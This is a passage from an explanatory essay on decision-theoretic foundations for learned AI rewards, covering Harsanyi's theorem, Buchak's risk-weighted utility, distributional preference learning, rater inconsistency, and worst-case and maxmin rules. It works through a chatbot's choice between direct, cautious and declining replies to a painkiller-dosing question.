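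- Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, argues that before decision theory, words like "well-being" did not pick out a precise quantity. Harsanyi was then free to measure well-being by von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, and the dispute is about the meaning of a word.
- Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) start from a utilitarian ranking of outcomes that involve no risk. If that ranking extends to gambles in a way that meets the theorem's conditions, then the theorem ranks outcomes by a weighted version of the utilitarian sum.

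For a learned utility, the issue is more than verbal because someone has to decide what the raters' numbers represent. If −400 is a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, the theorem supports averaging it. If −400 is an amount of well-being, the theorem supports averaging some function of it, and that function may be curved enough to make Cautious the better reply.

### Buchak's risk-weighted utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak rejects the idea that a utility scale can contain all of a person's caution. On her account, a rational person has utilities, probabilities and, as a separate matter, an attitude to risk. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, gives the rule. Order an option's possible utilities from worst to best as u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, and let P₂ be the probability of getting at least u₂, P₃ the probability of getting at least u₃, and so on. Then

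risk-weighted expected utility = u₁ + r(P₂)·(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)·(u₃ − u₂) + …

The risk function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(P) = P, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(P) = P², a possible improvement is weighted by less than its probability, so the person is more cautious. If r(P) = 0 for every P below 1, only the worst outcome counts.

Buchak's example is a choice between a start-up and a dull, stable job worth 4. The start-up has a 20 percent chance of being worth 1, a 50 percent chance of 4, a 29 percent chance of 6 and a 1 percent chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, slightly more than the stable job's. With r(P) = P², its value is 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.10, so the stable job ranks higher.

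In the painkiller example, the same function gives Direct −400 + 0.9801 × 410 = 1.84 and Cautious 5.33. Decline stays at 0, so Cautious wins. The 1 percent chance of harm gets a weight of 1 − 0.9801, or about 2 percent. Much less caution would be enough here, because the two means are so close that Cautious wins with any exponent above about 1.06.

The main evidence for a separate attitude to risk is a pattern of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Risk and Rationality* presents it with three prizes called Bad, OK and Good. In the table, which uses the usual probabilities, the prizes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2.

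| Gamble | 89% | 10% | 1% | Expected utility | With r(P) = P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | OK | OK | OK | 1 | 1 |
| Risky | OK | Good | Bad | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| 11% chance of OK | Bad | OK | OK | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| 10% chance of Good | Bad | Good | Bad | 0.20 | 0.0200 |

Many people prefer Safe to Risky but also prefer a 10 percent chance of Good to an 11 percent chance of OK. No assignment of utilities fits both choices, because the two pairs of gambles differ only in the 89 percent column, where both gambles in a pair have the same prize. The last column of the table fits both choices. A defender of expected utility can call these choices irrational, or describe the outcomes in more detail, for example by including the regret of losing a prize that was certain. Buchak argues that the choices are a consistent way of pursuing one's aims, and she denies that following her rule exposes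 people to sure losses.

The rule has more problems when it is applied to many people. Buchak's *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017) uses it in the original position, which gives more weight to the interests of the worse off. Nebel's *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) replies that this method can recommend choices that go against everyone's preferences, and choices that guarantee a worse distribution.

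The prizes in the table illustrate the conflict with people's preferences. Suppose that 89 people out of 100 will get OK whatever happens, and that each of the other 11 can have either OK or a gamble with a 10 in 11 chance of Good and otherwise Bad. Everyone has the risk function P². The gamble is worth 1.65 to each of the 11, against 1 for OK, so they want it, and it affects nobody else. But someone with an equal chance of being any of the 100 people faces the Risky gamble, worth 0.9901, against 1 if everyone gets OK, and so would deny the 11 their gamble. *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* (Weithman, 2025) traces Buchak's defence of her view to a version of Harsanyi's assumption that people should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone.

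### One person at risk, or many people

The formula for mean utility is the same whether 1 percent is one user's chance of having liver disease or the share of users who have it. Harsanyi deliberately treats the two alike in his equal-chance argument, but there are reasons to treat them differently.

When a single user doesn't know their own health, that user bears both the possible gain and the possible loss. If the utilities in the table are that user's von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, the user would choose Direct, and an agent that picks Cautious overrides their preference. Among 10,000 users, however, the 100 or so with the disease bear the whole loss, and the gains go to other people. In *Another defence of the priority view*, Parfit (2012) discusses this difference between acts that could affect one person and acts that affect several, in reply to objections from the philosophers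 Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve.

If a million users have independent health conditions, the chance that Direct's total utility falls below Cautious's is less than one in a million. Disliking uncertain totals therefore gives a designer no reason to avoid Direct, and the only reason left is concern about who bears the harm. If the unknown fact is instead common to all users, such as a 1 percent chance that the drug is dangerous for everybody, the mean is the same, but the agent risks harming a million people at once.

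What users know also matters for Harsanyi's third premise, ex-ante Pareto. If none of the 10,000 users knows whether they have the disease, all of them would choose Direct, so ex-ante Pareto supports it. But everyone can predict that about 100 would object if they knew the facts. Greaves cites an argument by Marc Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve that choices should follow what people would want with full information, which is a reason to reject ex-ante Pareto. If the users with the disease know they have it but don't know that the dose is dangerous, agreement based on ignorance is an even weaker justification for Direct. Harsanyi's theorem still favours Direct in that case, because its premises fix how to trade off people's utilities in every choice, including those where people disagree.

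### What learned scores measure

These arguments concern utilities inferred from choices among gambles, but reward models rarely learn from such choices. Suppose a rater scores three replies 0, 6 and 10. These scores are von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities only if the rater is indifferent between the middle reply and a gamble with a 60 percent chance of the best reply and a 40 percent chance of the worst. Usually nobody asks raters about such gambles. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard questions in robotics often show raters fixed trajectories, although a robot's actions have uncertain results.

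Comparisons don't record how much better one reply is than another. Whitfill and Slocum collected amounts of money that do record this, but only for replies that raters could see, with no risk involved. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe other measures of well-being, such as asking how many years in one condition are as good as one year in a better one. Each relies on its own assumptions, and none necessarily agrees with a scale built from gambles.

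Harsanyi's theorem therefore gives a designer no reason to average raw scores. The designer could instead apply a concave function to the scores before averaging them. Such a function rises more slowly at higher scores, so a point lost at the bottom of the scale counts for more than a point gained at the top. A simple one doubles negative scores and leaves positive ones unchanged. In the painkiller example, Direct's average becomes 9.9 − 8 = 1.9 and Cautious's becomes 5.86 − 0.4 = 5.46, so Cautious has the higher average.

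This agent is cautious about scores but risk-neutral about the transformed scores, because it maximizes their average. It therefore satisfies all four axioms and cannot reproduce the Allais pattern. The designer has to transform each rating before averaging, because applying an increasing function to the mean wouldn't change how options rank. Fitting the transformed ratings by least squares then gives the scores the agent needs, so the designer doesn't have to learn a whole distribution.

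The function is hard to choose. The effect of doubling the negative scores depends on where the scale puts its zero. If the designer added 400 to every score in the table, none would be negative and the doubling would change nothing. One principled way to set the function is to ask raters about gambles, such as what chance of liver damage they would accept for pain relief. If their answers satisfy the axioms, the transformed scores are von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities.

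### Raters' own attitudes to risk

Questions about gambles introduce a new source of error, because people often violate the axioms when they answer. Prospect theory, developed by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, describes two common departures: people count losses more heavily than gains, and they give rare outcomes more weight than their probability. Tung and colleagues studied how these departures affect a learned reward. They simulated a robot moving among pedestrians, with seven possible actions and 50 random runs of each action per scene. They described each run by five features, including the distance kept from pedestrians, progress towards the goal and the number of collisions.

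The raters were also simulated. Some compared actions by expected utility, while others followed prospect theory and counted losses 2.25 or 3 times as heavily as gains. Under the study's weighting function, a 1 percent chance of the worst loss counts as roughly 6 percent for the milder prospect-theory raters and 12 percent for the more extreme ones. One learner modeled the raters as maximizing expected utility, and another estimated the reward together with the raters' attitudes to risk.

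Each learner did better with the raters it was designed for. With prospect-theory raters, the second learner chose better actions as its data grew, while the first remained further from what the raters would have chosen. Tung and colleagues suggest that the first learner fit the raters' cautious choices by distorting the reward. They describe the results as preliminary and leave tests with human subjects to future work. The study shows how raters' caution can distort a learned reward, but it does not establish how often this happens.

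If a reward has absorbed that caution, a pessimistic rule can count it twice. Suppose Direct's utility in the dangerous context is −80 instead of −400, and raters who judge the replies as gambles treat the 1 percent chance of danger as 6 percent. A learner that takes their choices at face value would infer harms about six times too large, −480 for Direct and −120 for Cautious:

| Learned harms | Scoring | Direct | Cautious | Choice |
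|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Mean | 9.1 | 5.66 | Direct |
| Accurate | Losses doubled | 8.3 | 5.46 | Direct |
| Six times too large | Mean | 5.1 | 4.66 | Direct |
| Six times too large | Losses doubled | 0.3 | 3.46 | Cautious |

Neither the raters' overweighting nor the doubling is enough to reject Direct, but together they are.

Whether a pessimistic rule overweights rare contexts a second time depends on what raters judge. Raters who score a reply for their own situation, and know what that situation is, have no probability to overweight. Their scores may still exaggerate losses, but the designer accounts for how common each context is only when combining ratings from different people, so a pessimistic rule does not repeat an earlier overweighting. Raters who judge a reply for an unknown user have to weigh the possible users themselves. They may give vulnerable users too much weight,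 or they may fail to account for them, as the language-model judge in Kempermann and colleagues' study appeared to do when it rated advice for a generic user.

A designer can check whether scores reflect raters' caution about risk by asking the same raters to score single outcomes and then choose among gambles over those outcomes. If raters turn down gambles with higher average scores, they are showing caution that the scores don't capture, and applying a pessimistic rule to the scores could add it. Applying the same rule to a utility fitted to the choices would count that caution twice.

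## How can the spread of utility across hidden contexts be learned?

To avoid Direct because of its harm in dangerous contexts, an agent needs some record of that harm. A mean of 5.9 doesn't provide one, because a reply worth 5.9 to every user has the same mean. A designer can build in some caution by transforming ratings before averaging them, but has to choose the function in advance. Rules based on the worst context, a low percentile or the width of the distribution require an estimate of how each option's utility varies between contexts.

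### Repeated ratings of one option

The simplest method is to have many people rate the same option and keep every rating. If 10,000 randomly chosen users each report what Direct is worth to them, about 100 will report −400. The share of reports at each value estimates the distribution of u(a, z).

Real ratings also contain errors. If the errors average zero and are unrelated to the context, then

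variance of ratings = variance of utility across contexts + variance of errors

Such errors cancel in the mean, but they widen the distribution of ratings. Decline is worth 0 to everyone, yet if rating errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, the lowest 1 percent of its ratings will fall below about −7. A pessimistic rule applied to the raw ratings would penalize Decline for harm it doesn't cause.

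Asking the same people twice can separate the two terms. When a person rates the same option again in the same context, the true utility hasn't changed, so any difference between the ratings is error. Half the average squared difference estimates the error variance. With the same errors, ratings of Cautious would have a variance of about 15.8. The squared difference between repeat ratings would average 18, so the error variance would be 9 and the remaining 6.8 would be variance across contexts. The calculation fails if people remember their first answer or make the same mistake twice, because it then counts the repeated error as real variation. It also corrects only the variance. To recover the shape of the lower tail, a designer would also have to know the distribution of the errors.

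People also use rating scales differently. One rater's scores may run from 40 to 60 and another's from 0 to 100, even if they feel equally strongly. A common remedy is to subtract each rater's average score and divide by that rater's standard deviation, but this can erase real differences in how much the outcome matters to each person. In the college-grant example, the grant information changes a high-income student's utility by 1 and a low-income student's by 20. If each student rated only replies with and without the information, rescaling would make them look equally affected.

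### Distributional preference learning

Most preference datasets contain comparisons, with only a few judgements of each reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning (DPL), which uses comparisons to fit a distribution of utilities to each option, and tested two versions of it.

The mean-and-variance model gives each option a bell curve. A neural network reads the prompt and reply and outputs a mean μ(a) and a standard deviation σ(a). If the utilities of options a and b are independent draws from their curves, the difference between them also follows a bell curve, with mean μ(a) − μ(b) and variance σ(a)² + σ(b)². Therefore

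probability that a beats b = Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²) )

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. When a wins a comparison, the loss is minus the logarithm of this probability. If a's mean is one point higher and both standard deviations are 1, a should win 76 percent of the time. If b's standard deviation rises to 3, the figure falls to 62 percent.

The categorical model uses ten evenly spaced utilities from 0 to 1, and the network outputs a probability for each. Write p_i(a) for the probability that a has the i-th value. The model then takes every pair of values for the two options:

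probability that a beats b = sum over i and j of p_i(a) · p_j(b) · w(i, j)

where w is 1 if i is greater than j, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise. The loss is again minus the logarithm. To stabilize training, Siththaranjan and colleagues added a small bonus for spread-out probabilities, which pushes the estimates towards more spread than the comparisons alone support.

Both models infer the spread of an option's utility from how often it beats different alternatives. Suppose option A is equally likely to have the highest or lowest utility, while options B and C always have the same middling utility. A and B each win half their comparisons with C, counting ties as half a win. Against an option that is always slightly better than middling, A still wins half the time, but B never wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on the toy case with options from 0 to 1, and DPL correctly gave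 wide distributions to the options above 0.8, where the unrecorded variable affects utility.

Both formulas treat the two utilities as independent draws, although in a real comparison one rater in one context judges both replies. A context that raises or lowers the utility of every reply by the same amount doesn't change any comparison, so DPL can't detect the shift.

### How much the visible features explain

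Siththaranjan and colleagues summarize a fitted model with a version of r-squared, a standard measure of how well a regression explains its data:

r² = variance of μ(a) across options / (variance of μ(a) across options + average variance of the fitted distributions)

The first variance is the variation in utility that the option predicts. The second is the variation left within each option, so 1 − r² is the share of the total that the model attributes to hidden context. With the true utilities in the painkiller example, the variance of the means across the three replies is 7.4. The average variance within a reply is 557, almost all of it from Direct, which gives an r² of about 0.013. r² doesn't distinguish good surprises from bad ones, so a rare windfall would lower it as much as a rare disaster of the same size.

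The team fitted both models to HH-RLHF, where the hidden context was whether a label referred to helpfulness or harmlessness:

| Training labels | r², mean-and-variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both models had the lowest r² on the combined data, so DPL detected the mixture without information about which objective each label came from. This is good evidence that a fall in r² can reveal a hidden context as strong as two conflicting objectives. The absolute values are much less informative. On the helpfulness labels alone, the share of variation attributed to hidden context was 11 percent under one model and 37 percent under the other, although both learned from the same comparisons.

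The team later used the lower tails of these distributions to choose between safe and harmful replies. The reliability of these tails depends on what can be learned about them from comparisons.

### What comparisons cannot reveal

Theorem 3.4 shows that comparisons cannot always identify the option with the higher mean utility. The proof compares two options, a and b, in two cases. Option a is always worth 0. Option b is worth 3 in context 1 and −1 in context 2 in the first case, and 1 and −3 in the second, so b has the higher mean only in the first case. Raters split evenly between the options in both cases, so an algorithm that receives only the winners must return the same scores each time. Those scores must therefore rank the options incorrectly in at least one case.

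The same argument applies to the tail, since raters would still split evenly if b were worth −3,000 in context 2. A model's estimate of how bad the bad outcome is therefore comes from its assumptions. Suppose a designer fits the mean-and-variance model to comparisons of Direct with Decline, fixing Decline at 0 with no spread. Direct wins 99 percent of the time, so the fit places Direct's mean 2.33 standard deviations above 0. The 1st percentile of a bell curve lies 2.33 standard deviations below its mean, so the fitted 1st percentile for Direct is 0, whether the true harm is 1 or 400.

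The categorical model has a similar problem. Its loss depends only on which of two values is higher, so moving the lowest value from 0 to −40 wouldn't change the loss. The designer chooses the spacing between values, and it can't be corrected using comparisons.

Comparisons with more options can narrow the range of possible utilities. If the data included a reply known to be worth −100 to everyone, users in dangerous contexts would prefer it to Direct, which would show that Direct is worth less than −100 to about 1 percent of users. But if a harm is worse than every other option in the data, the comparisons don't limit how bad it could be.

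*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an ambiguity that remains even if utilities follow bell curves. Adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number, leaves all the win probabilities unchanged. Neither change affects how options rank by mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, or the value of r². However, raters compare only replies to the same prompt, so each prompt could have its own constant and multiplier. The comparisons then don't show whether replies to a medical question vary more in utility than replies to a request for a poem.

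A worse ambiguity arises when a prompt has only two replies, as in many datasets. Suppose A beats B 69 percent of the time. This is consistent with A's mean being one point higher than B's and a combined standard deviation, √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²), of 2. Subtracting one standard deviation from each mean puts B ahead if all the spread belongs to A, but A ahead if it all belongs to B. The network has to learn how to divide the spread from comparisons of similar replies to other prompts.

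Fang and colleagues collect two extra yes-or-no labels for each reply, recording whether its utility exceeds a low threshold and a high one. Under the bell-curve assumption, the two shares of "yes" answers determine the mean and standard deviation. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 10, and 84 percent of answers put the reply above 0 but only 16 percent put it above 10. The thresholds then lie one standard deviation either side of the mean, so the mean and standard deviation are both 5. In a simulation, a model trained with these labels recovered the true means and variances, while models trained on comparisons alone did not.

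The tests on real data are less conclusive about hidden context. The datasets had no threshold labels, so the team created them using scores from another reward model or a language-model judge. With these labels, the learned means and standard deviations were less strongly correlated, and the reward models usually predicted preferences more accurately. But each reply got a single score, so the added labels did not record any disagreement between people about that reply. Some of the improvement may come from the extra information about quality in those scores.

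Choices can be more informative under strong assumptions about the shape of the distribution. *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning* (Hudson, Charlin and Frejinger, 2026) simulated drivers who chose the lowest-cost route through a road network, with costs that varied between drivers. The learner was given the features of each road and the share of drivers who used it, and adjusted a distribution of costs until simulated drivers produced the same shares. It recovered the true parameters, up to changes that don't affect choices, when the assumed family of distributions was the right one. For a chatbot, nobody knows the right family, and picking the wrong one matters most for rare harms.

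### Quantile regression

If a dataset contains scores, a designer can estimate percentiles without assuming a bell curve. Least squares finds the mean, and quantile regression finds a percentile by penalizing errors unequally. For a score y, an estimate q and a target share τ, the loss is

- τ·(y − q) if the score is at or above the estimate;
- (1 − τ)·(q − y) if the score is below it.

Let F be the share of scores below q. Raising q slightly reduces the loss by τ per unit for each score above it and increases the loss by 1 − τ per unit for each score below it. These changes cancel when τ·(1 − F) = (1 − τ)·F, which holds only when F = τ. At τ = 0.05, overestimating a score is penalized 19 times as heavily per point as underestimating it, so the best estimate has 5 percent of scores below it.

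The reward model in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) uses a language model to turn each prompt and reply into features, then fits 19 percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th, for each of 19 attributes such as helpfulness, truthfulness and safety. A second network uses the prompt to assign the attributes weights that add up to 1. Each percentile of the final distribution is the weighted average of that percentile across the attributes. Using only the mean of this distribution, the model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, against 90.8 for a similar model that predicts one number per attribute. These scores show that the model predicts preferences well on average, but they are little evidence of whether its tails are accurate.

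Three features of the design limit what it reveals about hidden context:

- The lowest percentile is the 5th. Direct is worth 10 at every percentile from the 5th to the 95th, so a perfect fit would return 10 nineteen times, and averaging these values would put Direct's mean at 10 instead of 5.9.
- Averaging percentiles can hide conflicts between objectives. If a reply always scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and the weights are equal, every percentile of the result is 0.5. The fitted distribution has no spread, although the reply is excellent by one standard and terrible by the other.
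- When a dataset has one score per reply, the percentiles describe how scores vary among replies with similar features. That variation may come from differences in quality that the features miss. Dorka leaves training on raters' raw, conflicting labels for the same reply to future work.

The choice of distribution matters for the other methods too. A bell curve with Direct's true mean and standard deviation (5.9 and 40.8) has a 5th percentile of about −61, but the true 5th percentile is 10. The curve also has a 1 percent chance of falling below −89, while the 1 percent of users who are harmed actually get −400. It therefore shows moderate harm to many users who aren't harmed and understates the severe harm to a few.

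*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He et al., 2026) adds that ten-level models are limited by the width of their steps, and that fitted percentiles can be unstable in the tails or cross, for example when the estimated 5th percentile exceeds the 10th. Its model instead starts from random noise and gradually refines it into a score for the reply. Repeating this gives a sample of scores that can have several peaks, and the samples had more separate peaks where repeated human ratings disagreed more. With comparison data, however, the training targets are artificial, because the preferred reply's target is always the same distance above the rejected one's. A catastrophic reply and a slightly clumsy one get the same target if each loses its comparison, so more flexible distributions don't overcome the limit in Theorem 3.4.

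### Three kinds of spread

A wide distribution over scores can mean several things, and they call for different responses:

| Source of spread | In the painkiller example | Effect of more ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden contexts | Direct is worth 10 to most users and −400 to a few | The estimate improves, but the spread remains |
| Limited data | The designer doesn't know whether Direct's mean is 5.9 or 5 | The spread shrinks to nothing |
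| The agent's own randomness | Two users in the same context get different replies | None |

The first two can differ greatly in size. Across users, Direct's utility has a standard deviation of 40.8, however many people rate it. The standard error of its estimated mean is 40.8 divided by the square root of the number of ratings, or about 4.1 with 100 ratings and 0.41 with 10,000. Even with 10,000 ratings, the standard error is larger than the 0.24 by which Direct's mean exceeds Cautious's.

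Recording the context does reduce the first kind. If the chatbot asked every user about liver disease, health would become an input to the learned utility, and each group could have its own score. DPL estimates only the spread across hidden contexts. It does not separately measure the uncertainty that comes from limited data, which designers often estimate by training several reward models and checking how much they disagree.

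Whether a model can represent disagreement between raters depends partly on where it puts the randomness. *RewardUQ* (2026) points out that in a Bradley-Terry model the reward is a fixed number and only the rater's choice is random. Any uncertainty about the reward then comes from limited data. Disagreement between raters brings the scores of the two replies closer together, so the model can't distinguish replies that are about equally good for everyone from replies that different people strongly prefer. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) fits a distribution over quality levels, using its width to measure the model's confidence and its shape to capture disagreement between raters. A wide distribution could therefore reflect either low confidence or disagreement, so a designer doesn't know whether to collect more ratings.

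The agent's own randomness is different again because the designer controls it. Language models usually choose words partly at random, so the same user may get Direct on one occasion and Cautious on another. Penalizing low scores among an agent's replies doesn't make it cautious about hidden contexts if each score is already an average over those contexts. Direct would score 5.9 every time, higher than Cautious, so the penalty would favour Direct.

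### Ratings without a settled preference

All these methods treat a rating as evidence of what an option is worth to somebody. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is often false for the value-laden questions that matter most in alignment. They draw on survey research showing that people answer questions about which they have no opinion, and form many preferences only when asked. They divide ratings into four types, and their examples of the first three come from people who scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once, on a scale up to 100:

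- A non-attitude is an answer with no preference behind it. One rater gave a polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.
- A constructed preference depends on what the rater happens to notice. A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 from the same person, who may have seen it as balanced once and evasive the other time.
- A measurement artifact comes from carelessness or confusion about the task. A reply that only repeated the prompt got 47 and 1.
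- A genuine preference reflects what the rater values and is usually stable.

The team found 44 cases in the PRISM dataset where repeat scores differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions describe only large inconsistencies and depend on the team's judgement of the content, because a large change counts as a non-attitude when the reply gives no plausible reason for a preference.

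PluriHarms introduces a dataset of harm ratings from 0 to 100 and compares each rater's scores for prompts with the same meaning but different wording. The two scores differed by at most 15 points in 71 percent of 281 comparisons and by more than 30 in 17 percent. One rater gave scores of 100 and 0 to two similar requests to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. The comparisons cover only three pairs of equivalent prompts, so the exact rates may not generalize, but the results suggest that some of the apparent spread across people is variation within each person.

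For a pessimistic rule this is a serious problem, because a score of 10 for a harmless greeting looks like evidence of a context in which the greeting is bad. Repeat ratings can expose such scores, but not differences in how people understand the question. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean informative will be consistent, and so will one who always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Their readings are hidden context, just as the two labelling objectives are in HH-RLHF. Ghafouri and colleagues would rewrite the instructions so that everyone answers the same question, which is better than making the agent cautious about an ambiguity the designers created.

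Discarding inconsistent raters is riskier. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters scored harm about 13 points higher on average, and filtering out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissive judgements. But the scale could explain part of the link, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The team leaves open whether filtering improves reward models.

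The missing preference also matters less for some utilities than for others. If people have no settled view about the tone of a greeting, more ratings won't uncover one, and the measured spread gives the agent no reason for caution. But the harm a full dose does to someone with liver disease doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the reply, so when raters contradict themselves about it, a designer can use medical evidence instead.

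## What does a worst-case rule choose, and what does it cost?

Once a designer knows how an option's utility varies between contexts, the simplest way to make the agent cautious is to score each option by its utility in its worst context:

worst-case score of a = minimum over z of u(a, z)

In the painkiller example, Direct scores −400, Cautious −20 and Decline 0, so the agent refuses to answer. Refusing lowers mean utility by 5.9 compared with Direct. Among 10,000 users, 9,900 go without a benefit of 10 each so that 100 can avoid a loss of 400 each. The trade looks worse when compared with Cautious, because the agent gives up 58,600 points of benefit to spare 100 users a loss of 20 each.

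How often the dangerous context occurs doesn't affect this choice. The agent would still refuse if only one user in a billion had the disease, or if Cautious were worth −0.1 to that user, because an option worth 0 to everyone beats any option worth less than 0 to anyone. But refusals aren't always worth 0. If some users who get no answer guess a dose and hurt themselves, so that Decline is worth −30 in some context, Cautious has the best worst case. A worst-case agent's tendency to refuse therefore depends heavily on whether its designers counted the harm that refusals do.

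### Minimax regret

A related rule, minimax regret, compares each option with the best one available in the same context. The difference in utility is the option's regret in that context, and the agent picks the option whose largest regret across contexts is smallest.

| Option | Regret in ordinary contexts | In sensitive contexts | In dangerous contexts | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
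| Cautious | 4 | 6 | 20 | 20 |
| Decline | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Decline is again the best option, but by a smaller margin, because regret includes the benefit lost by refusing. If Cautious were worth −5 in dangerous contexts instead of −20, its largest regret would be 6 and the agent would choose it, whereas the worst-case rule would still select Decline.

Unlike the worst-case rule, minimax regret has the drawback that adding an option the agent would never choose can change its choice among the others. Suppose Cautious stays at −5 and we add a fourth reply, Alarm, which tells every user to go to hospital. Alarm is worth 20 in dangerous contexts and −30 in the others. In dangerous contexts, Cautious's regret rises from 5 to 25 and Decline's rises from 0 to 20. The agent therefore switches from Cautious to Decline, even though it would never choose Alarm, whose largest regret is 40.

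### The worst-off group

Research on language models often takes the minimum over groups of people instead. A policy is the agent's whole way of choosing replies, across all prompts and including any randomness. The designer averages the policy's utility within each group and judges the policy by the lowest average:

group score of a policy = minimum over groups of (average utility of the policy within the group)

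This can give a very different answer, because each average hides the differences inside a group. Suppose a fifth of users are over 65, and 3 percent of them have the liver disease, against 0.5 percent of younger users. The overall rate is still 1 percent. Sensitive contexts make up 4 percent of each group. The table shows the lowest group average for each reply under three ways of dividing the same users:

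| Groups | Direct | Cautious | Decline | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By health, as in the original example | −400 | −20 | 0 | Decline |
| By age | −2.3 | 5.14 | 0 | Cautious |
| By a trait unrelated to health | 5.9 | 5.66 | 0 | Direct |

Randomizing can also raise a policy's group score. If one reply is worth 10 to the first group and 0 to the second, and another is worth the reverse, always giving the same reply leaves one group with 0. Choosing between them by coin toss gives both groups an average of 5. Scoring each reply by its own worst context doesn't capture this gain, because both replies score 0. Randomizing wouldn't help in the painkiller example, since any chance of Direct or Cautious leaves users with liver disease worse off than a refusal would.

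### From Wald to sets of probabilities

The statistician Abraham Wald defined minimax decision rules in a 1939 paper, according to the University of St Andrews' *Abraham Wald*. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) gives the example of an inspector who must accept or reject a batch of manufactured goods after testing only some of them. The inspector doesn't know what share of the batch is defective. For each possible share, an inspection procedure has a risk, which is its expected loss including the cost of testing. A minimax procedure minimizes the largest of these risks. Wald's rule thus already took the worst case over possible distributions, averaging the loss under each one.

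Wald also showed that a statistical decision can be treated as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The inspector picks the procedure and nature picks the defective share. Planning for the worst makes sense against an opponent who wants the agent to fail and can choose the context. But a chatbot's choice to give direct answers doesn't make liver disease more common. For hidden contexts of this kind, the better argument for a worst-case rule is that nobody knows the probabilities.

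Daniel Ellsberg described the standard example in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to bet on. No single probability of red in the second urn explains this, because red and black can't both have a probability below one half. *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (2012) presents maxmin expected utility as one way to resolve the conflict between such choices and the usual axioms.

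The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler developed maxmin expected utility in 1989. In their model a person has a set C of probability distributions instead of a single one, and values an option by its lowest mean utility over the set:

maxmin expected utility of a = minimum over P in C of (average of u(a, z) when contexts follow P)

If the set contains every share of red between 40 and 60 percent, and utility is proportional to money, a $100 bet on either colour from the second urn is worth $40. The same bet on the first urn is worth $50.

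Their theorem uses a weaker version of the Independence axiom, which applies only when the option mixed into the other two is equally good in every context. It adds an axiom called uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. The second urn shows why someone might accept this. A bet on red and a bet on black are worth $40 each, but tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to back is worth $50, because it gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains.

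The other axioms are that preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and that an option at least as good as another in every context is at least as good overall. Anyone whose preferences satisfy all the axioms ranks options by their minimum mean utility over some closed and convex set of probability distributions. The theorem does not specify how large the set is. It supports the pure worst-case rule only for someone whose set includes every possible distribution, even one in which all users have liver disease. *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types using the MINthenMAX Decision Model* (2016) axiomatizes the pure minimum by building on Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms, but it needs stronger assumptions than theirs. A designer who knows that the disease affects roughly 1 percent of people has no reason to make those assumptions.

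### Rules between the mean and the minimum

Considering a smaller set of context distributions gives a rule between mean utility and the worst case. Suppose the designer can only put an upper limit on the share of dangerous contexts, and keeps the other two kinds in their ratio of 95 to 4. Direct and Cautious both get worse as dangerous contexts become more common, so each has its lowest mean utility at the limit.

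| Upper limit on dangerous contexts | Direct | Cautious | Decline | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9 | 5.66 | 0 | Direct |
| 2% | 1.8 | 5.40 | 0 | Cautious |
| 10% | −31 | 3.33 | 0 | Cautious |
| 25% | −92.5 | −0.56 | 0 | Decline |
| 100% | −400 | −20 | 0 | Decline |

The agent chooses Cautious for any limit between about 1.06 and 22.8 percent. A little doubt about the frequency rules out Direct, but the agent refuses to answer only if the designer thinks more than a fifth of users might have the disease.

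Another way to build the set is to trust the estimated frequencies except for a fraction ε of cases, which could fall in any context. An option's mean is lowest when that whole fraction falls in its worst context, so

score = (1 − ε) · mean utility + ε · worst-case utility

Setting ε to 0 gives the mean, and 1 gives the worst-case rule. Cautious overtakes Direct when ε reaches about 0.06 percent, and Decline overtakes Cautious at about 22 percent. Raising ε enlarges the set, which can lower an option's score but never raise it. *A Framework for Measures of Risk under Uncertainty* (2021) uses this property as its axiom of uncertainty aversion.

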